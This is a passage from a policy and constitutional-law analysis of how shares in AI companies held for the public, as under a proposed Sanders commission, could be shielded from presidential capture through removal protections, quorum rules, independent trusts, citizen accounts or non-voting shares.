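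Congress might try to protect the public's representatives from removal by having the Federal Reserve's governors vote the AI shares. In a footnote, however, the majority said it was not suggesting that Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy. Voting shares isn't quite regulation, but the same objection could apply, because electing an AI company's directors has little to do with monetary policy.

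### Dismissals while the courts decide

Before the June rulings, Trump had dismissed dozens of officials with for-cause protection, according to the Congressional Research Service. Members of at least eight agencies sued. While the cases continued, the Supreme Court let Trump keep Slaughter out of office, along with Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board and Cathy Harris of the board that hears federal employees' appeals. The Court let Shira Perlmutter, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, keep working.

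Fifteen months passed between Slaughter's dismissal and the final ruling. Companies usually elect directors every year, so if a president unlawfully fired the public's representatives, their replacements could vote in at least one election before a court stopped him. The ruling in Cook's case confirms that a judge can keep an official in place during a lawsuit, but the official must first show that she is likely to win.

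### Is voting shares an executive power?

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill would protect members of its Independent Commission for Democratic AI from dismissal in the same words that the Court struck from the FTC's statute. Sanders introduced the bill 11 days before that ruling.

The commission's defenders could argue that the government would be acting as an owner, because the commission would have none of the FTC's executive powers. It couldn't write rules for the industry, fine a company or sue one for breaking the law. It would vote shares under state corporate law, as a teachers' pension fund does, and a company would lose nothing it was entitled to when its largest owner voted for a different director.

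But the Court has already rejected a similar argument. In *Collins v. Yellen*, in 2021, it struck down the Federal Housing Finance Agency director's protection from removal. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes the case as one of several steps toward the FTC ruling. The agency had taken over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and assumed the powers of their shareholders and directors. A lawyer whom the Court had appointed to defend the protection argued that the agency acted as a private party when it ran the two companies. The justices answered that the agency still had to carry out a federal statute and could put the public's interests ahead of a company's.

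Sanders's commission would have the same two features. It would have to use its votes to promote goals that Congress set, and its directors could pursue those goals at the company's expense. It would also hold shares that companies were forced to issue, which makes it harder to describe as an ordinary investor. The bill places it inside the Treasury Department, whose head answers to the president.

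In 1790 Congress set up the Sinking Fund Commission to buy back government debt on the open market. Its members included the vice president, the chief justice and cabinet secretaries. Slaughter cited it as an early agency with some independence. The Supreme Court replied that the president could have removed even the vice president and the chief justice from the commission, though not from their main jobs. If buying back debt for the public was executive work, voting the public's shares probably is too.

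The commission would therefore probably lose its for-cause protection in court. A body that held smaller stakes and had to vote them only for the best financial return would have a better case, but it could not do most of what Sanders wants. Congress could also create a body that inspected AI developers and reported to lawmakers but voted no shares. That body would have a stronger claim to independence than one that chose directors, because the Court said Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own work, and it contrasted investigating and informing with the power to bring lawsuits.

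If a court struck down the protection, it would have to decide whether the rest of the law could stand without it. The justices did not settle this question for the FTC, but in earlier cases they removed only the invalid clause and left the agency in place. A court that did the same here would leave half the votes in every large AI company with seven people whom the president could fire at will. The bill has no fallback for this, but Congress could add one, for example by suspending the fund's votes if its commissioners lost their protection.

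There is also a democratic argument against the protection, whatever the courts decide. Commissioners whom no elected official could dismiss would control half the votes in an entire industry. Roberts added that agencies independent of the president often become more obedient to Congress. That seems especially likely when two congressional leaders write the lists of candidates.

### Can Congress give the president a list?

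Sanders's bill requires the president to choose commissioners from congressional leaders' lists. Congress may set qualifications for an office, such as experience managing a pension fund, but the Court warned in *Myers* that qualifications must not narrow the president's choice so far that they become "in effect, legislative designation." The bill allows a list with only one name, which would narrow the choice that far.

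A longer list would be easier to defend because the president could still choose, and his nominee already needs the Senate's approval. Federal law also makes him choose local judges for Washington, D.C., from lists of three that a nominating commission prepares. But those judges don't exercise his executive power, and congressional leaders don't write the lists. When leaders of Congress recommend candidates to head the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, the president may nominate someone else. The justices who decided *Slaughter* would probably read the bill's lists as advice or strike them down.

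Whether the lists were binding would matter most when the president's opponents controlled Congress. If they were, he could fire commissioners he disliked but would have to replace them with people his opponents had suggested. With advisory lists, he could nominate a loyal ally and ask the Senate to confirm her.

The majority and minority leaders of both houses of Congress each recommend candidates to the president for the Election Assistance Commission, which advises states on running elections. This is fairer than the arrangement in Sanders's bill, which gives the minority no such right. Letting the minority submit its own lists would help prevent one party from filling the bill's commission with its allies, but only as long as presidents respected those lists.

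### Are the public's directors federal officers?

If the company directors the commission elected were federal officers, the Appointments Clause would govern how they were appointed, and the president might have a constitutional right to fire them.

Under *Buckley* and later cases, an officer holds a continuing government position and exercises significant authority under federal law. A director of OpenAI or Anthropic does neither. She gets her powers from Delaware law and the company's charter, and shares them with directors whom private owners elected.

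Congress can't settle whether someone is a government officer by saying so in a statute, though. When it created a board to oversee company auditors in 2002, it made the board a private nonprofit and declared that its members were not government officers. But when *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) reached the Supreme Court, both sides agreed that they were. The Court then struck down the rules for removing members, who could be removed only for cause, and only by officials whom the president could also remove only for cause.

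Amtrak is a closer comparison because it is a company with a board of directors. The Supreme Court treated it as part of the government in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation*. The president appointed six of its eight outside directors, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation (Amtrak)*. If a federal statute let a fund fill most of OpenAI's board, the company's directors would be harder to treat as private.

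If the directors turned out to be federal officers, the bill might let the wrong people appoint them. Only the president, a court or the head of a department may appoint inferior officers. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, the Court let the members of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) do so because the SEC is a part of the executive branch that doesn't belong to any other department. Sanders's commission would be inside the Treasury Department, so a company that disliked its public directors could argue that the commission had no right to appoint them.

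If the public directors are not officers, the president couldn't dismiss them directly, and the commission couldn't dismiss them mid-term. Delaware law normally requires a majority of the voting shares to remove a director, and a fund with exactly half would be one share short. A public director who resisted the White House would therefore be fairly safe until the next election of directors, unless private shareholders joined the effort to remove her. At that election she would need the commission's support to keep her seat, so a president who controlled the commission could replace her.

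The public might also find it hard to learn what these directors had done. The U.S. Senate bill calls for an annual report on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company, but it also forbids commissioners to serve on those boards. Read literally, the reporting rule covers nobody, though Congress could easily correct it.

### How quickly a president gains a majority

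Suppose a commission has seven seats, one term ends each year, and all seven commissioners oppose a new president when he takes office. Suppose too that nobody leaves early and that the Senate confirms each of his nominees immediately.

If the commissioners have for-cause protection, a new president can replace only those whose terms have ended. His appointees hold one seat in his first year, two in his second and three in his third. The fourth vacancy gives them a four-to-three majority in his fourth year, shortly before he leaves office or begins a second term. Until then, the commissioners he inherited can elect company directors against his wishes.

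If a new president can dismiss commissioners at will, he can remove all seven on his first day. The Senate must confirm four replacements before his appointees form a majority, but the commissioners who opposed him can no longer vote.

This example assumes that some terms expire each year, but Sanders's bill does not stagger its five-year terms. A replacement for a commissioner who left early would serve only the rest of that term, so terms that began together would keep ending together. The bill also doesn't let commissioners stay on until their successors arrive, so all seven seats could be empty at once. The table compares these schedules with the Federal Reserve's, where governors serve 14-year terms and one term ends every two years.

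| When terms end | When a new president has filled four of seven seats, if he can't dismiss anyone |
|---|---|
| One each year (assumed) | In his fourth year |
| One every two years, as at the Federal Reserve | In his eighth year |
| All seven together every five years, as in Sanders's bill | When the terms end, which would happen during four out of every five presidential terms |

If the president can remove representatives at will, all three schedules give the same result, because he can empty the seats immediately and fill them as fast as the Senate confirms replacements.

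For-cause protection also shields bad commissioners. If the outgoing president had filled the seats with cronies who used the votes to reward his donors, the new president would have to wait until his fourth year to outvote them, unless he could prove misconduct. Staggered terms slow down an honest reformer as much as someone who wants to misuse the votes. They make sense if a sudden takeover is the greater danger, but they can prolong a takeover that has already happened.

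An administration trying to capture the commission would have particular reason to target its chair. Under the bill, the chair could hire and fire most of the staff outside civil service rules, although the other commissioners would have to approve the executive director. The bill pays commissioners by the day, which suggests that many would work part-time and rely on the staff to follow dozens of companies. By replacing the chair, a president could therefore quickly change who advises the other six commissioners.

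### What the Senate can still do

Even if Congress can't protect commissioners from dismissal, it can make replacing them harder or limit what a commission with too few members may do. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, quorums and supermajority votes among the tools Congress still has.

The Senate could refuse to confirm a replacement for anyone the president fired without good reason. This would deter a president who needed new commissioners in order to act, if enough senators were willing to defy him. It would do little when his own party controlled the Senate and supported the dismissal.

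A president might also be able to avoid the Senate for a while. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act lets presidents fill many senior posts temporarily with acting officials. It excludes members of boards that run independent agencies, but Sanders's commission would be part of the Treasury. Congress excluded the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which sits inside the Energy Department, by naming it separately in the Act. Unless Congress also excluded Sanders's commission by name, a president could argue that he could appoint acting commissioners. That argument might fail, because lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies after a dismissal.

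### How empty seats defeat a party cap

The bill's cap of four commissioners from any one party limits how many allies a president can appoint, but it doesn't require any commissioners from another party. He could dismiss three opponents, leave their seats empty and keep four members of his own party without exceeding the cap.

The FTC's statute allows no more than three of its five members to come from one party. After Trump dismissed some members and others left, it had only two, both from his party, according to the National Law Review. The agency could keep working because its rules base the quorum, the minimum number of members needed for a valid decision, on how many members are in office.

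Sanders's bill sets no quorum for the commission. Courts normally assume that a body needs more than half its seats filled to act, which would be four of seven here, but the commission might try to adopt a rule like the FTC's, which counts only sitting members. A president could then dismiss six commissioners and let the remaining one vote shares worth trillions of dollars.

Congress could prevent this by requiring five members for a quorum. Only four could come from the president's party, so at least one outsider would have to be present, though the other four could still outvote her. Requiring five votes for every decision would be stronger, because at least one outsider would have to agree. In general, if a decision needs *v* votes and one party may hold at most *c* seats, that party needs at least *v* − *c* votes from outside it. With a cap of four, a six-vote rule would require two outsiders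 to agree.

These rules seem safer in court than for-cause protection. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. The party cap is less secure. In 1989 William Barr, then head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, argued that requiring members from particular parties violates the Appointments Clause. If a court agreed, a president could fill all seven seats from his own party and easily reach five votes.

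A president might also dismiss outsiders until he found one who would cooperate. An independent who shared his views would count as an outsider, and she would know that her predecessor had been dismissed. A supermajority rule works best when the Senate insists on nominees who have shown that they can resist pressure.

### What happens when nobody can vote

Quorum and supermajority rules can stop a president from using the public's shares, but they also let him prevent anyone else from using them. If the commission needed five members to act, he could block it by dismissing three and nominating no replacements. The U.S. Senate bill gives him 30 days to nominate someone after he receives a list of candidates, but it sets no deadline for congressional leaders to send the list and no penalty if he misses his. An uncooperative Congress could therefore keep the seats empty too.

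Other agencies have lost their quorums. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump dismissed Wilcox. The Election Assistance Commission needs the votes of three of its four members to act, and it lacked a quorum from late 2010 until early 2015 because seats stayed vacant. During that time, it couldn't adopt new national guidelines for voting machines.

If nobody represented the public's shares at an AI company's shareholder meeting, the existing directors would usually benefit. Under Delaware's default rule, a majority of the voting shares must be present for a meeting to be valid. If the fund owned exactly half and sent nobody, the meeting would be one share short even if every other shareholder attended. The existing directors would stay in office until the company could hold a valid election. A private shareholder could eventually ask a court to order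 a meeting without the usual quorum, but the fund's votes would still be missing.

A company can also lower its own requirement to as little as a third of the shares. Private shareholders could then elect the board by themselves. Management would usually get the directors it wanted, since it normally proposes the only candidates.

If half the shares went unvoted, management could not pass most mergers or charter changes, because unvoted shares have the same effect as votes against them. But the company could keep training and releasing models, which rarely requires a shareholder vote.

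Under this arrangement, a president who wanted to help a friendly founder could leave a few seats empty, and the public would then have no vote in choosing the directors who oversaw the founder. He would not have to order the public's directors to approve an unsafe product or explain why they had voted for it. Someone mainly worried about presidents might accept that risk, since a president can't direct votes that aren't cast. For Sanders, who wants public votes to restrain the companies, leaving the shares unvoted would defeat much of the purpose of owning them.

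## Placing the shares with trustees, an independent fund or citizens

A president who can dismiss the public's representatives can control their votes, and a president can also block those votes by leaving the seats empty. Congress could try to avoid both problems by giving the shares to people whom the president neither appoints nor dismisses. The shares could go to trustees chosen by private groups, to an independent fund, or directly to citizens.

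Handing the shares to another federal agency would probably not protect them from capture by a later administration. In *Public Equity Stakes in U.S. Economic Policymaking*, Palladino proposes a "public asset manager", either inside the Treasury or as an independent agency, that would hold the government's stakes and use its votes and board seats for public goals as well as financial ones. The government would gain professional managers, but since the Supreme Court's ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, a president could probably dismiss the heads of even an independent agency.

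### Two American trusts

During the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion in return for shares with about 77.9% of the company's votes. The New York Fed did not want to vote the shares itself, because controlling an insurer might conflict with its role in bank supervision and monetary policy. Under the New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009), three trustees held the shares for the benefit of the Treasury.

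Congress created the National Railroad Retirement Investment Trust in 2001 to invest money for railroad workers' pensions. By statute, the trust is not a federal agency and its trustees are not federal officers. The Railroad Retirement Board, a federal agency, pays the pensions.

| | AIG Credit Facility Trust | National Railroad Retirement Investment Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the trustees | The New York Fed, after consulting the Treasury | Rail unions pick three, railroads pick three, and those six pick a seventh |
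| Who can dismiss them | The other trustees, if unanimous, or the New York Fed for untrustworthiness, neglect of duty or a serious charge of dishonesty | Whoever picked them |
| Whose interests they must serve | The Treasury's | Those of railroad workers, retirees and their families |
| Who can end the trust | The Federal Reserve Board, by withdrawing its authorization | Congress |

### What the AIG trustees did

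The AIG trustees had wide discretion on paper. Under the trust agreement, they had to vote a set way on four changes to AIG's charter and needed the New York Fed's approval to sell any shares, but they could otherwise vote as they judged best. They could not work for the New York Fed, the Treasury or AIG. They also could not elect anyone to AIG's board who had been a senior official at the New York Fed or the Treasury in the past year. If only two trustees were available and they disagreed, they had to follow the advice of AIG's independent directors.

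In practice, the trustees were close to the New York Fed, which had appointed them. *Statement of the Trustees of the AIG Credit Facility Trust* (Considine, Feldberg and Foshee, 2009), their testimony to Congress, states that Jill Considine had just finished six years as a director of the New York Fed, Chester Feldberg had worked there for 36 years, and Douglas Foshee chaired the board of a Federal Reserve branch in Houston. The trustees chose not to build their own staff of analysts and relied at first on information from the New York Fed, the Treasury and AIG. When the trust needed a new trustee in 2010, the Treasury recommended Peter Langerman, according to the New York Fed.

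The trustees faced their hardest public test in March 2009, months after AIG's rescue, when the company paid about $165 million in bonuses to employees of the division whose losses had nearly destroyed it. Members of Congress demanded that someone stop the payments. The trustees could have threatened to replace the board, but instead they asked AIG's chief executive, Edward Liddy, to review pay across the company by the end of the year and report to them every quarter. Considine and her fellow trustees argued that if they became a "shadow board," AIG would be unable to recruit good directors and taxpayers would lose money.

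This restraint is some evidence that trustees can resist popular pressure to run a company, but weak evidence that they would resist a president. The trustees, the Treasury and the New York Fed all wanted AIG to repay the government, and nobody had asked the trustees to use their votes against that goal.

The AIG trust closed in January 2011 and its shares passed to the Treasury, according to the New York Fed's *FRBNY Ends AIG Assistance with Full Repayment* (2011). Officials who answered to the president then held the controlling stake. A trust for AI shares would need a rule about who gets the shares when it ends, or a president could wait for it to expire.

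Trustees appointed by the New York Fed might be somewhat safer today than those appointed by a cabinet department, since the Supreme Court has exempted the Federal Reserve from its ruling on dismissals. But the New York Fed created the AIG trust under its emergency lending powers, which would not cover a gift of shares from a healthy AI developer.

### What happened when the White House wrote to the railroad trust

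The railroad trust has faced a more direct attempt at political influence. The White House (2020) wrote to the Railroad Retirement Board on July 7 to complain that the trust had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in Chinese companies. Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, and Larry Kudlow, Trump's chief economic adviser, named the surveillance company Hikvision and the telecommunications company ZTE. They asked the Board to respond within eight days and to "demand" that the trust act swiftly.

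The Board's chairman, Chorlé (2020), replied the next day that he could not tell the trustees how to invest. The Board could sue them if they broke the law, but Congress had not given it the power to choose their investments. He also said the trust had reported holding no shares in either company. The Board forwarded the complaint to the trust and held a conference call with it on July 29. Bragg (2020), in *Update from RRB Labor Member on NRRIT investments*, wrote that the trust sent a formal reply the next day. He told railroad workers that the trust already screened out companies of the kind the White House had described.

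The retirement fund for federal employees responded differently when the same two officials objected, in May 2020, to its plan to track an index that included Chinese companies. The president appoints the fund's five board members, and Trump had recently announced nominees for three of the seats. The board postponed the plan, citing the pandemic and the coming change in its membership.

These cases are not perfectly comparable. The railroad trust said it did not own the shares the White House complained about most, so it never had to refuse to sell them. The White House may also have had good reasons to worry about Chinese investments. Still, it could threaten to replace the federal employees' board, but not the railroad trustees.

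The railroad trust also avoids empty seats. A trustee whose term has ended stays in office until a successor arrives. If the unions or the railroads cannot agree on a trustee within 60 days, a court can appoint an umpire to settle the dispute. A quorum is five of the seven trustees, so the three from one side and the independent trustee cannot decide matters without someone from the other side.

### Could the railroad model hold AI shares?

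Unions and railroads watch the trust closely because Congress linked railroad payroll taxes to the size of the pension reserves, so bad investments can eventually raise taxes on both railroads and their workers. No group has an equally obvious reason to watch over the public's shares in AI companies. Congress could let state treasurers, public pension funds, unions and universities each choose some of the trustees, but these groups would have less of their own money at risk, and some would have their own political aims.

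The railroad trustees' duties would also be a poor fit for a large AI stake. The trustees must vote their shares solely in the interest of the pension system and normally spread their investments to avoid "disproportionate influence over a particular industry or firm." A trust that held half of every major AI company, as Sanders proposes for his fund, would have that kind of influence. A trust with 5% of several companies would fit the model better.

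The model's legal strength depends on whether courts would treat the trust as private. Congress cannot make it private just by calling it private, as the case of the U.S. Institute of Peace showed in 2025. Congress created the Institute in 1984 as an independent nonprofit corporation to help resolve conflicts abroad. The president appointed twelve of its fifteen board members with the Senate's consent, and the law limited his power to dismiss them. The other three were the secretaries of state and defense and the president of the National Defense University.

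Trump dismissed the appointed members on March 14, 2025. The three remaining members then replaced the Institute's president and transferred its headquarters to another federal agency. In May, Judge Beryl Howell ruled the dismissals unlawful and called Trump's actions a "gross usurpation of power," according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules Trump lacks authority* (2025). By then, the Institute's lawyers counted four employees at headquarters and no active programs, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *USIP v. Jackson* (2025).

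The ruling stood for little more than a month before three D.C. Circuit judges suspended it on June 27, 2025, while the government appealed (*United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson*). They found that the Institute was probably exercising the president's power over foreign affairs when it helped arrange ceasefires and peace talks. In December the State Department renamed the Institute after Trump.

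The three officials who held seats because of their government jobs made the takeover easier, because they were the whole board once Trump had removed the other members. A trust for AI shares that reserved even one seat for the Treasury secretary would face the same danger unless it required more members for a quorum.

The D.C. Circuit applied the test from the Amtrak free-speech case. Under that test, a corporation is part of the government if the government created it by special law, did so to further its own objectives, and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The Institute met all three conditions. The railroad trust clearly meets the first and probably the second, because it finances pensions that a federal agency pays. But the government appoints none of the trustees, so the trust is private under this test, and the president has no constitutional right to dismiss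 them.

A court might still treat the trust as part of the government for reasons other than who appoints the trustees. In *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government partly because Congress and the president set its goals and supervised its budget. If Congress gave a trust detailed instructions about AI safety and then closely monitored its votes, the trust would look more like Amtrak. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the trustees a simple duty to the beneficiaries, but they would then have less authority to restrain a company that was profitable but dangerous.

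If a court decided that the trust was part of the government, the president could gain the right to dismiss trustees, and the trustees' appointments might also be invalid. Trustees who exercised significant federal authority would be officers under the Appointments Clause, which does not allow unions or railroads to appoint officers. The trust might then have no valid trustees until Congress passed a new law. Its design is therefore safer than a federal commission if courts accept the trust as private, but possibly worse if they do not.

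The law on dismissals is still developing. In November 2026 an appeals court blocked the firing of the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, and upheld a law that protects its editorial independence (Keys, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump administration's firing of VOA director*). That law allows the director's removal only with the approval of a separate advisory board. Congress could try to protect trustees in a similar way, though the government might appeal the ruling and a president could dismiss the advisory board's members first. On November 17 the same court was still considering Trump's attempt to remove members of two other boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

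### Going around the people who hold the shares

An administration that cannot dismiss an organization's leaders may still be able to cut off its funding. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting distributed federal grants to American public radio and television stations. Under its founding law it was not a government agency, but the president appointed its directors. In April 2025 Trump told three of its five remaining directors that they were dismissed. They sued and continued to serve. In July Congress withdrew about $1.1 billion that it had already approved for the corporation, and in January 2026 the directors voted to dissolve it.

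A trust with its own shares would be less exposed, because it would not need a yearly grant to keep its main asset. It would still have to pay for staff and lawyers, and AI shares may not pay dividends for many years. AIG advanced its trustees money for their expenses, including a salary of $100,000 each. An AI developer could do the same, but the law would have to fix the amount. Otherwise, the company could cut the funding of trustees who questioned it.

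A government can also leave the holder of a golden share in place and put pressure on the company instead. In 2019 Yandex, Russia's largest search engine, gave a golden share to a new Public Interest Foundation. Hult (2025), in *With his ‘golden share’ in U.S. Steel, Trump turns to a mechanism*, reports that outside observers saw the foundation as a proxy for the government and that it could temporarily replace Yandex's management. The foundation could also block a buyer from acquiring a large stake. Yandex's founders hoped these powers would reassure the Kremlin without giving it direct control.

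The compromise lasted less than three years. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian law restricted what Yandex's news service could show about the war, and later that year the company sold the service to VK, a rival with close ties to the state. In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent sold the whole Russian business to a group of managers and Russian investors for about $5 billion. The government required owners from "unfriendly" countries to sell at a discount of at least half. Through censorship law and its control over foreign companies' exits, the government could impose these changes whatever the foundation did.

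Russia's courts and parliament did not restrain its president as the American courts and Congress might. But the American government also has strong powers over AI companies, and has used export controls to take Anthropic's best models offline. A trust can keep an administration from misusing the votes attached to the public's shares, but not from using these other powers against the company.

### Funds that a government owns but does not run

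Norway, New Zealand and Alaska have public investment funds with some independence from the politicians who created them. None is as independent as the railroad trust, because elected officials choose the people who run all three funds.

Norway's central bank manages the country's oil fund, which owns small stakes in thousands of foreign companies. The government appoints the bank's executive board, and the finance ministry sets the fund's rules. The bank decides how to vote the shares and publishes most of its votes five days before each shareholder meeting. It is not allowed to hold more than 10% of any company's voting shares.

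The bank can also sell shares in companies that behave unethically, on the advice of a separate ethics council. In August 2025 the bank excluded Caterpillar, an American manufacturer whose bulldozers Israeli authorities had used to destroy Palestinian property. The U.S. State Department objected. Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, later warned that the ethical rules might force the fund to sell shares in the largest American technology companies. In November parliament suspended new exclusions while the government reviewed the rules.

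An elected parliament changed a public rule in an open vote, so this was not capture in the usual sense. But parliament limited the managers' freedom once using it threatened to become expensive. The central bank could exclude a machinery company, but parliament stepped in before the bank could apply the same rules to companies that made up a large part of the fund. An American fund concentrated in AI companies would face the same conflict between its managers' freedom and the expense of using it from the start.

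New Zealand relies more on publicity. Its Superannuation Fund invests money to help pay for future state pensions, under a board known as the Guardians. The finance minister may recommend only candidates a nominating committee has proposed, and must first consult the other parties in parliament. This gives the minister less freedom to appoint an ally than a president would have under an advisory list. But the minister can have a Guardian removed for any reason the minister believes justifies it, without proving misconduct.

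The minister may also tell the Guardians what risk and return the government expects, but must do so in writing and publish the instruction. The Guardians must consider the instruction but do not have to follow it, and it may not conflict with their duty to invest on a prudent, commercial basis. Before winning the 2008 election, the National Party promised to make the fund invest 40% of its money in New Zealand. In 2009 its finance minister, Bill English, instead directed the Guardians to look for more opportunities to invest at home, without setting a quota.

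Publishing the direction seems to have softened a political demand, perhaps because English knew that lawyers and journalists would compare it with the Guardians' legal duty. Publication would do less to stop a minister who made the same request privately. An American version could require trustees to publish every communication from the White House about a vote, including informal ones, which would at least make it illegal to hide a private request.

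In Alaska, the governor appoints all six trustees of the Permanent Fund. Two are members of his cabinet, and four are members of the public with staggered terms, whom he can remove only for cause. In December 2021 the trustees voted 5–1 to dismiss the fund's chief executive, Angela Rodell, soon after its investments had returned nearly 30% in a year. They gave no detailed public explanation. Rodell suspected political retaliation. She had warned against withdrawing more from the fund than its rules allowed, while Governor Mike Dunleavy wanted larger payments to residents.

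Lawyers the legislature hired to investigate found no evidence that Dunleavy had ordered the dismissal. The trustees he had appointed might have shared his views or disliked working with Rodell. It is very hard for outsiders to tell an independent decision from one made to please the governor. For-cause protection covered the public trustees but not the chief executive, who knew the most about the fund and had been the most willing to object. A trust for AI shares would need to protect its senior staff too, or require the trustees to explain a dismissal publicly.

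### Whom do independent trustees answer to?

If a president cannot dismiss trustees, voters cannot remove them by electing a new president. This is a serious objection to a trust that could choose the leaders of the whole AI industry, because its trustees might become complacent, favor the companies they oversee, or pursue their own idea of the public good for decades.

Critics of the railroad trust have made a similar complaint. The Railroad Retirement Board Office of Inspector General's *Limited Oversight of the National Railroad Retirement Investment Trust* (2018) reports that the trust had not publicly identified more than $17.4 billion of its investments, over two-thirds of its assets at the time. It also criticizes executive pay, a conflict of interest involving a former chief executive, and secret board minutes. The Retirement Board had stayed at a distance to protect the trust from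 political interference, but it kept no records of the oversight it did carry out. Federal inspectors general have no authority over the trust because it is not a federal agency.

The Railroad Retirement Board Office of Inspector General also estimated that the trust had generally earned less than cheap index funds from 2006 to 2015, and that this might have cost railroads and their workers between $200 million and $1.2 billion in extra taxes in 2015 alone. The trust disputed nearly all of these findings, and the Board disagreed with them too. The estimate depends heavily on which index funds one chooses for comparison.

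Other evidence is more favorable to the trust. It earned an average of 8.5% a year from 2003 to 2013, slightly more than the law's drafters had expected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Railroad Retirement Board* (2014). The Railroad Retirement Board (2026) reports that the pension system's assets grew from $20.7 billion when the trust began to $31.1 billion at the end of 2025, after the trust had sent $35.9 billion in earnings to the Treasury for benefits. These figures show that the trust has remained solvent and useful, but not whether a more closely supervised fund would have done better.

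Unions and railroads can remove the trustees they chose for the railroad retirement trust, an accountant must audit the trust every year, and Congress receives an annual report. The Railroad Retirement Board can sue if trustees break the law. But the law does not require anyone to review how well the trust performs. GAO's *Retirement Security* (2014), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the trust had commissioned such reviews even though no written rule required them. Congress could make these reviews mandatory without letting a president choose the trustees.

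The trustees' independence depends partly on who can sue them. The president appoints the Railroad Retirement Board's three members, so a hostile president might press them to sue trustees he disliked or to overlook misconduct by those he favored. Such a suit would succeed only if a judge found that the trustees had broken the law. If citizens could also sue, the president could not decide alone which cases went ahead. In *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020), however, the Supreme Court held that retirees with fixed pensions could not sue over alleged mismanagement because the outcome would not change their own payments. Citizens whose yearly payments depended on the value of an AI trust would have a better argument for being allowed to sue, though each would have little money at stake.

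Trustees with narrow goals are easier to hold to account. If their only job is to earn a return, anyone can compare their results with the market's, but trustees who must also promote public safety and fair competition can justify almost any vote. The democratic objection is therefore weak against trustees who hold 5% of a company and vote for its long-term value. It is much stronger against trustees with Sanders's five goals and half the votes, and auditing them would not fully answer it.

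Each new power for Congress or a federal agency to direct the trustees would also make the trust look more like part of the government in legal terms, and so easier for a president to control. Audits, published votes and private lawsuits are safer because they let outsiders judge the trustees without directing them.

### Shares in citizens' own accounts

Citizens could own the shares directly, without trustees to represent them. A president could not vote shares that belonged to 340 million people, and if the government tried to take the shares back, the Constitution would require it to compensate their owners. This would be a strong protection against capture, but it does not determine who would vote the shares.

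Few citizens would have much reason to vote their shares. If OpenAI's proposed 5% stake were worth $42.6 billion, an equal division would give each American about $125 in shares. Reading a company's voting documents would take hours, and one person's vote would almost never change the result. Even small investors, who chose to buy their shares, typically vote only about 30% of them.

Suppose citizens own a fraction *s* of a company and vote a fraction *c* of their shares, while other shareholders vote a fraction *t* of theirs. Citizens then cast *sc*/(*sc* + (1 − *s*)*t*) of all votes. If citizens own half the company and vote 30% of their shares, while other shareholders vote 70% of theirs, citizens cast 30% of the votes. If citizens vote only 5% of their shares, they cast less than 7% of the votes. Citizens would also disagree with each other. If their 30% split 60 to 40, the side with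 more of their votes would gain a net advantage of only six points.

Spreading the public's shares widely would usually benefit management, much as leaving them unvoted would. At a company with a powerful founder, it could leave the founder almost as free as if the public owned nothing. That would suit someone who wants only to share the profits, but it would not suit Sanders.

A fund manager would probably hold the shares on citizens' behalf. The law that created Trump Accounts requires their money to stay in low-cost funds that track an index of mostly American companies until the year the child turns 18. The accounts could not hold donated AI shares directly unless Congress changed that rule. The Treasury could sell the shares and deposit the cash, so families would receive the money and no official would gain a vote. If the shares went into an index fund, the fund's manager would normally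 vote them.

Placing citizens' shares with fund managers would shift the political pressure to the managers. In 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the largest index fund managers, alleging that they had used their shares in coal companies to reduce coal production. Federal agencies also regulate these firms. If the Treasury also chose which manager received tens of billions of dollars in citizens' shares, a president could reward a manager that voted as he liked.

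Czechoslovakia's experience suggests that widely distributed ownership can quickly end up in a few hands. In the early 1990s its government let citizens buy books of vouchers cheaply and exchange them for shares in state companies. Citizens placed roughly 70% of the first round's vouchers with investment funds. Banks in which the state still held large stakes ran many of the largest funds. As a result, institutions with ties to the government cast many of the votes, even though citizens were the owners on paper. Because small investors could not supervise the fund managers, some managers also stripped companies of their assets.

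American securities law is much stronger than Czechoslovakia's was, and Congress could forbid citizens to sell their shares for some years. Congress could also let each account holder choose an organization to vote her shares, from a list that might include unions, consumer groups, investor associations and AI safety organizations. Ten independent organizations would be harder for a president to capture than one commission, and any organization that voted badly could lose its supporters.

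Most people would probably never choose an organization, so the default would matter more than the list. If 5% of account holders chose one, whoever set the default would direct the other 95% of the public's votes. Congress could make "mirror voting" the default by law, which would split the unassigned votes in the same proportions as private shareholders' votes. If private shareholders backed management by 60 to 40, the unassigned shares would too, leaving the result unchanged. A president could not direct those votes, and the public would have influence only through the people who had chosen an organization.

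## Limiting what the shares can vote on or veto

A president who gains control of the people holding the public's shares gets only the powers that those shares carry. If the law makes the shares nonvoting, or fixes in advance how they must be voted, he has little reason to replace those people. Limits can similarly protect a golden share, because an official who may block only a few kinds of decision, for stated reasons, has less to bargain with than one who may block anything. But the same limits also restrict an honest administration that wants to stop a reckless company.

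### Shares without votes

The simplest limit is to give the public non-voting shares, so the government can't elect directors. Delaware law still lets the owners of a class of shares vote on a charter change that would harm that class's rights. A president could use this vote to protect the value of the public's stake, but not to change who runs the company.

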